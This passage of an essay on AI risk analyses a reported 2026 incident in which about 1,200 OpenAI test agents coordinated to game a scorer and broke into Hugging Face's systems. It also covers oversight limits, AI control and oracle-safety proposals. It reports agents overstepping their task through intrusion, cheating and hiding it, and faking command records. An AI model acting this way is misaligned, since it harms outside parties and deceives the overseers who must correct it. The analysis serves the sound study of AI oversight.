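*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.) Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes on an internal service that supplied agents with software, and it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200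 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents were looking for a way to cheat. They had quickly worked out what data they needed to hand in, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some hoped to find clues on Hugging Face, and on 11 July this search grew into an attack that about 700 agents joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back. OpenAI reports that the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

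OpenAI had not set up the scoring check the agents expected, so they could have passed by handing in the data they already had.

### How capable the agents were

The agents were better than most people at finding flaws in software, including previously unreported ones. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose METR time horizon depends heavily on how cheating is counted. According to OpenAI, the research model is comparable in scale to Sol and was trained to persist and to work with other agents.

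The agents' judgement was often poor. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Others confidently predicted, on very little evidence, when their computers would restart, and were wrong. Several set off alarms they had installed themselves, then apologised to the group. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

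Together, though, they could do things that no single agent could. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Some agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets left behind small programs to report on the scoring to the others, although a malfunction could have made those agents fail. One program revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones alone.

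### When each company noticed

OpenAI has published a detailed record of what its staff saw:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
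- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had put the software service out of action, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the service and restarted its tests on 7 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in, having cut off the agents three days earlier. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
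- On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about other activity by its agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and realised that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them in response to the attack.

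Responders at OpenAI had known about a message board for more than three weeks by then, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know the board existed or see how much the communication between agents mattered. People understood parts of what was happening, but nobody had combined what they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this more bluntly as a failure to act on several warnings.

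Hugging Face first detected the attack with the help of AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This ordinary improvement would also help against human attackers.

### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face reported recovering about 17,600 of the attackers' actions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It described them as "thousands of small, automated decisions, executed at machine speed" (quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had published its technical account by 29 July, about two weeks after it cut off the agents. OpenAI's full report and the independent report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

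Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, the transcripts would contain nearly two billion words, more than the 1.5 billion a person could read in the 50 working years assumed earlier. They therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

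Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but admit they might not have noticed. They expect careful human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though people could not have done the work in six days.

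The records were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

The reconstruction changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which could see only the agents' actions, inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that most wanted to understand the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 seemed mainly to want this, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the motives, which often overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Still, a company that believed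 Hugging Face's explanation might hide the solutions better, which would not have stopped agents that wanted to understand the scorer.

Neither explanation involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. The agents fit Wiener's example of a machine that pursues points even when that goes against what its owners want.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. The scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms for access as extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

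### Readable messages that nobody was reading

Nobody had the job of reading the message board as it grew, but the volume of messages alone did not make oversight impossible. About 63,000 of the posts were messages rather than files, which is one every seven seconds over five days. At ten seconds a message, reading them all would take about 175 hours, so half a dozen people working in shifts could have kept up for most of that time. Understanding them would have been harder, because the agents wrote in strings of abbreviations that meant little without the context.

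No team could have followed the reasoning behind the messages in five days, because that meant reading 1,300 enormous transcripts. People could check each piece but not the whole, which is the kind of incomprehension that a collective superintelligence might cause. Here, a much less capable group of agents caused it through volume and speed. That supports the weaker version of step 2 of the scale argument, in which people run out of time, but not the stronger one.

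Software can read faster than people, and OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe but was not in place for the test. Although this claim comes from the company whose safeguards failed, it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of other companies' agents using message boards similar to those in this test.

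### When code outgrows its reviewers

Software companies have a milder version of the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers made 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year.

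The company reached that point after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

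These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but that the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes showed no clear sign of needing extra fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that reverts do not capture every defect or show whether code will be hard to maintain. Each developer chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot establish the exact size of AI's effect.

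So people can stop reading much of what AI produces, at least for a while, without visible harm. This is some evidence that unread output isn't dangerous in itself. But the company had asked for this code, and counting reverts is a poor way to detect harm that someone has tried to hide.

Later research suggests that the pattern is not confined to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when contributors were weighted differently. Among people who ran fleets of agents, however, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations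 to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume leads developers to use AI for reviewing. About a quarter of the developers surveyed used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, so AI was beginning to influence what people read.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them. He estimated that the computing power used to build the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

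The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. It could also run 317 million copies for one year.

Karnofsky argued that such a population could make money, find human allies and set up computers beyond its owners' control. He thought humanity would be in serious danger if the copies worked together against people, even if no copy was more capable than a person. He took the copies' hostility as given.

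The estimate of the number of copies may be too high, because reasoning models do a lot of computation before they answer, which may make each useful copy expensive to run. Genewein and colleagues add that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity may both need the most advanced systems, which may also be the most expensive to run. But they expect the kinds of mental work AI can already do to become cheap even if the best models hardly improve. Anyone could then run large numbers of fairly capable agents.

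Copies also have no bodies, but Karnofsky answered that they could recruit people or control machines remotely. The July agents had a chance to try enlisting people when they found a way to send email. One of them considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but worried that this might count as manipulation and asked the group for permission. Ethical objections stopped the plan even though the agents were already attacking a company, but it would be unwise to rely on such objections.

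The July attack is evidence against another objection, that hundreds of millions of copies might not cooperate. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in, and agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the rest. But agents also undid one another's work and quarrelled over it. They also had similar tasks, which gave them a reason to help each other that copies with unrelated jobs might lack.

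Similar systems may also make the same mistakes. Hundreds of the agents worked for days to deceive a scorer that did not exist, while a group of human attackers would probably have included someone who doubted that it existed.

Finally, copies depend on computers that people control. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, nobody had decided to end the attack, and they suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. A group of agents can be vulnerable to shutdown until it has its own computers. But stopping one group may not be enough. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material left by the earlier ones and used it to regain control of the software service.

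The incident therefore makes one part of Karnofsky's argument much easier to believe, that AIs can coordinate on a large scale without superhuman ability. It is weak evidence for the rest, because about 700 agents got into part of one company for less than three days, while his argument involves hundreds of millions of copies defeating every government.

### Whether people can learn from each failure

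Somebody who thinks superintelligence poses a distinct risk can accept that human-level systems might be extremely dangerous, but argue that people can study, test and correct them because people can understand each piece of what the systems do. In July the investigators could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it and read the agent's reasons for writing it. OpenAI shut down the research model and reported the flaws in the software service to its developer, and both companies changed their monitoring. If some of the records had contained reasoning that no person could follow, people might not have known what to change.

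This difference is real, but it helps only if people have time to use it. The investigators were able to understand the attack weeks after it ended because the damage was limited. After an irreversible disaster, understanding the records would come too late. The two cases also overlap. If a million human-level systems worked together well enough to outperform any large organisation of experts, they would be a superintelligence by the definition used here, even if people could understand each one.

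Some safeguards also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. Deterrence works only if the system wants to avoid the penalty. ExploitGym's instructions warned agents that they would fail if they used any approach other than the specified one, and many responded by trying to hide what they had done. Others thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little left to lose, and agents recruiting for risky experiments used this to persuade them.

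The table compares five safeguards. "E" marks entries that rest mainly on evidence, and "A" marks entries that rest on argument. The evidence is indirect because no AI yet matches a person across most mental tasks, so the first column relies on current models. The second relies on about 1,200 agents and on studies of code review rather than on a million systems.

| Safeguard | One human-level system | A million human-level systems | A superintelligence |
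|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Good for average behaviour, poor for a single run (E) | Poor: staff saw warning signs from May but did not foresee the attack (E) | Perhaps the outcome, if people know its aims, but not its moves (A) |
| Review of plans | Works if a reviewer has time and the relevant knowledge (E) | Patchy: people review a smaller share as volume grows (E) | May fail even with unlimited time, if its thinking is of a higher quality (A) |
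| Testing | Finds common faults, but rare ones need thousands of runs (E) | Tests of separate agents can miss what a group will do (E) | People cannot safely test whether it would overpower them (A) |
| Investigation afterwards | Manageable, because people can read the records themselves (E) | Possible but slow, and dependent on unreliable AI help (E) | May come too late or find reasoning that nobody can follow (A) |
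| Deterrence | Works only if the system cares about the penalty (A) | Weak: the threat of failing led many agents to hide their cheating (E) | Weak if people can neither detect its actions nor enforce a penalty (A) |

Better AI monitors could improve several entries in the middle column, since software can read as fast as agents can write. But the monitors may be closely related to the systems they watch, as Sol was, and might miss the same problems or even cooperate with those systems. People would then have to check the monitors, though reading a sample of their work would take much less time than reading a million transcripts.

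## AlphaFold, companies and states: whether scale alone makes something dangerous

Losing the ability to check a system leads to harm only if the system's aims differ from people's and it has the means to pursue them. Critics of the scale argument say that great ability guarantees neither. They can point to powerful things that people rely on every day even though nobody fully understands them.

### AlphaFold

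AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, and nobody can work it out by reading the amino acid sequence alone. In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists regard a score around 90 as comparable in accuracy to experimental results. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

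Nobody can explain in detail how AlphaFold arrives at a particular protein shape. Biologists rely on it anyway, because they can compare its predictions with experiments and because it estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. As with the Riemann proof, they can evaluate the result without following how it was produced. AlphaFold also has no goal it pursues, since it only takes in a sequence, produces a set of coordinates and stops.

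AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the idea that ability beyond human understanding is dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence against the full argument from scale, because it outdoes people in only one field, where experiments can catch its mistakes. People can also use a program that has no aims of its own for harmful ends, such as helping to design a toxin. It is harder to say whether anyone could build a system with the abilities of a superintelligence that still pursued no goals.

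### Many services instead of one agent

Vinge had criticised Drexler's early proposal to confine superhuman machines. Drexler returned to the problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that AI could become superhuman at every task without any one system having long-term goals. Companies would develop many separate services, each doing a particular job with limited time and resources. A superb translation service, for example, would need broad knowledge of the world, but its job would end with the translation. Developing new services could also be a set of bounded jobs, so AI could improve AI without any system having self-improvement as a goal.

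The main doubt is whether systems given bounded jobs will stay within them when they interact. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave each agent one job and meant it to work alone, yet about 1,200 of them ended up working together. The attack does not refute Drexler, because his services would not have to be persistent agents like those. But limiting each system's task does not limit what a group will do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also warns that narrow AI systems could collude.

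### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world. Removing any one of them should prevent most of the danger. They propose building a general system, Scientist AI, that would have no goals and could only answer questions with probabilities, so that if one restriction failed, the other would remain.

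Today's language models learn first by imitating human writing and then from people's approval of their answers. Bengio and colleagues worry that the first stage passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second teaches models to say what people want to hear. Scientist AI would learn to explain its data instead. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the process in more detail:

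1. Software rewrites the training text to show who claimed what. An advertisement for a diet that cures diabetes becomes a record that a company said so. Whether the diet works becomes a separate question.
2. A predictor learns to weigh many possible explanations of these records. It favours explanations that fit the data and are short.
3. When someone asks a question, the predictor averages the answers that the different explanations give and reports a probability.
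4. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the answer. It withholds any answer that the predictor expects to be too likely to cause harm.

The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new pesticide equally well, but one implies a 1% chance that it will wipe out a region's bees and the other implies 31%. An ordinarily trained model could rely on either theory, so its estimate might be 1%. Scientist AI should average the two and estimate 16%, so a rule that blocked anything with a risk above 5% would stop the pesticide.

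The predictor could also supervise agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and controls would add further protection.

A predictor might still develop a hidden goal. The 2025 paper responds that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to state, which lowers its initial weight. Each extra bit of description halves that weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The 2026 paper relies more on the training process, which doesn't reward the predictor for what happens after people read its answers. The paper also argues that serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors, with the predictor underestimating the danger each time someone asked about a different part of the same plan.

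Bengio and colleagues turn this into a formula. In any group of predictors that do about equally well in training, some share would be dangerous, and training might happen to favour those. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest such share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that the real ones are small, but they don't measure them.

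The result also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors interacting, or agents that people build around the predictor. The paper specifies what the software in the first step must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. The predictor can predict only dangers that its data give some reason to expect. It might have missed the threat that early refrigerants posed to the ozone layer, as their inventors did.

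At step 2 of the scale argument, people who could not evaluate a plan themselves would have to decide whether to trust Scientist AI's estimate. They could test its estimates on everyday questions by checking whether events it rates at 5% happen about one time in 20, but this test would not work for catastrophes that happen only once.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, still affects the world through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is superintelligent, gets the most reward by escaping, and can give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. Under these assumptions, it would give that answer whether or not it was true.

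An oracle rewarded only for accuracy could also have an incentive to influence events. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran an experiment with imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on the oracle's forecasts. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made a profit of 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the profit rises to 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle would therefore have an incentive to announce 10.5, which would increase the profit by 75% although nobody had asked it to.

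Their solution is a counterfactual oracle. On a small, random share of occasions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down without reward before people read its answer. It therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which for this company is 6. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

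The drawback of this method is that the answers people read may be wrong. In the experiment, the oracle's errors fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts but not when people did. The method also depends on people not asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. If they did, the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

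A simpler precaution is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of harmless answers. But this becomes risky if people combine answers from several oracles, because the people who approved the individual answers have not checked every combination. Two oracles with 32 permitted answers each can produce 1,024 combinations.

Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so it would never earn a reward for steering events. That answers Armstrong and O'Rourke's main worry, provided the training works as intended. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach doesn't fully solve the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail would start a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive would keep its customers calm. Either forecast would prove correct, so aiming for accuracy can't determine which one to give. In the 2026 paper's design, the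 code surrounding the AI would make that choice by following explicit rules.

### Why buyers may prefer agents

A harmless predictor such as Scientist AI offers no protection if companies buy more autonomous systems instead. Many customers want a system that will do the work, whereas Scientist AI would tell them how likely various results are. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, an objection much like the one Vinge made to Drexler's rules in 1993. But they reply that science, at least, may not need agents. A predictor could identify the experiments most likely to decide between theories, and people could carry them out. They cite protein folding as the best-known success of specialised AI in science.

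A user could also easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking what action would best achieve some goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. The guardrail might block the answer, but an owner could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore say laws and treaties would be necessary too.

If agents will exist anyway, people might use Scientist AI to guard them. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That would mean training the guard on the same scale as the leading models. LawZero, the non-profit he founded for this work, started with $30 million. He hoped this would be enough to demonstrate the method and persuade governments, donors or AI companies to fund the rest.

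### Living with large organisations

Companies and states do have goals, and they can do far more than any one person. No one, including its leaders, knows everything a large government does. Companies and states are the nearest existing thing to a collective superintelligence, and law, competition and audits partly restrain them.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Regulators evaluated and approved the cars. In 2014, researchers from West Virginia University published measurements made on ordinary roads in 2013, which showed nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception to American regulators in 2015, when about 11 million cars had the software. The company paid large fines, and some employees went to prison.

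Investigators could expose Volkswagen's emissions fraud without understanding the whole company. They needed a test it had not prepared for and a government strong enough to punish it. Competition law can also restrain an organisation without anyone following its every decision, as when the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. But such restraint is partial and only modestly reassuring, because the fraud lasted about six years and states have started wars that killed tens of millions of people.

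The comparison with AI also fails because organisations are made of people, who mostly share ordinary human aims and can tell outsiders what they know. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected in 1989. AI agents sometimes report one another, as some did over the bug in the proof checker. But very few agents held back in the July attack, and copies of the same model may be less likely than thousands of people to include an objector.

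Organisations also work at human speed. Regulators had years to discover what Volkswagen was doing, while the agents at OpenAI went from their first notes to an attack in a few days.

Finally, rulers and managers need people to cooperate. In March 1920, troops seized Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within five days. An AI that depends on people for electricity and repairs has a similar weakness. It would lose that weakness if it could do this work itself or through machines it controlled.

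These differences are shrinking inside organisations too. A company that replaces its accountants and programmers with AI agents will have fewer employees who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Such companies may be harder to restrain, even if none of the agents is more capable than the employees it replaced.

### Whether capability brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" have made it harder to think clearly about AI, and that it is better to distinguish capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change the world. For example, a brilliant adviser whom nobody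 listens to is very capable but has little power.

On this view, people can keep capable systems from becoming powerful. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists methods including auditing, fail-safes and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. These methods limit the harm a system can do without requiring anyone to understand its plans. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

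They also expect AI to change society slowly. Narayanan points out in a presentation that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. It takes time to turn a new method into a useful product, and more time for people to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, at the end of a long chain of causes.

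Critics accept parts of this. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any previous technology has. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, argues that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will speed up adoption. Falling prices should also speed it up. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, or more, since 2023.

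*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what people will do when machines take over mental work. When machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that used their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will supervise AI. But at the software company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI wrote more of them.

Both sides can find support in the July attack. Better use of familiar controls, such as the monitoring that OpenAI had left out of the test, would probably have prevented much of the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But nobody had given the agents permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hacking directly produces power because it gets around the people who are supposed to grant access. The harm also came from a test, not from a product that customers had adopted. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating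 and coordinating?* that what agents did in the 2026 incidents would have counted as crime if people had done it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, AI did far better than professional canvassers. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, since giving a few pence to a children's charity barely goes against the donor's interests. In the political conversations, the AI's lead seems to have come from speed and volume. But those are forms of scale, and an AI adviser in real use would have no limits on either unless someone imposed them.

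### Whether intelligence has a single scale

*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) makes the more basic objection that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus from least to most intelligent, and a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities and that every mind has to trade some off against others. He compares a mind that tried to do everything to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well.

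A blog post replying to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that an AI would be dangerous if it exceeded people in just the skills that matter for predicting and influencing the world. A bloodhound can follow a scent far better than its owner, but this skill doesn't give it control over its owner. The post also argues that many human trade-offs come from biological limits that computers don't have: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a brain can use only so much energy. Among people, different mental abilities also tend to be correlated.

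The definition of superintelligence used here does not need a single scale either. If one system beats another at every task, it is ahead overall whatever weight each task gets. Kelly's objection is stronger against systems that are ahead in some respects and behind in others, as all systems were in 2026. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and also writes software, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a general-purpose mind must be mediocre at each job. Yet AI models still did poorly on some of METR's open-ended tasks.

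Kelly also found no evidence in 2017 that AI's abilities, as opposed to the resources spent on it, were growing exponentially. Genewein and colleagues cite a later international report that found faster progress on many benchmarks in recent years. This weakens his claim, but benchmarks don't measure intelligence in general, and METR's experience shows that estimates of growth depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

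His other main argument is against "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking, because experiments on living things take months or years. Computer simulations help, but they are fast only because they leave something out, and people still have to check them against reality.

AlphaFold partly supports Kelly's argument. It predicts protein shapes without new experiments, but it learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had taken decades to determine. The most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics and software, where a system can make a lot of progress without experiments. In medicine, AI systems have proposed new uses for existing drugs, but people still have to test whether the drugs work. So far, this roughly fits Kelly's argument. But the need for experiments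 offers little protection against harm that requires none. Hacking and fraud can happen as fast as computers operate, and persuasion takes only a conversation.

### A vast mind with good aims

A system could be beyond human understanding, have the means to act, and still have goals that are good for people. Yoshua Bengio told CBS News that intelligence can serve unethical goals (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*), and it can presumably serve ethical ones too. Instrumental convergence may be a reason to expect conflict, but it is an argument about goals and would apply equally to a system that people understood perfectly.

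Being unable to follow a system's plans is not evidence that the system is safe or that it will cause disaster. Suppose people think a new system is equally likely to have good or bad aims, then find they can't understand its plans. If a well-meaning system of the same ability would be just as hard to understand, they should still consider good and bad aims equally likely.

The odds would change if systems with good aims explained their plans more often than systems with bad aims. Suppose a system with good aims gave no explanation that people could follow for 20% of its plans, and one with bad aims gave none for 60%. A single unexplained plan would then triple the odds that a system had bad aims. But a capable system with bad aims might realise this and supply convincing explanations too.
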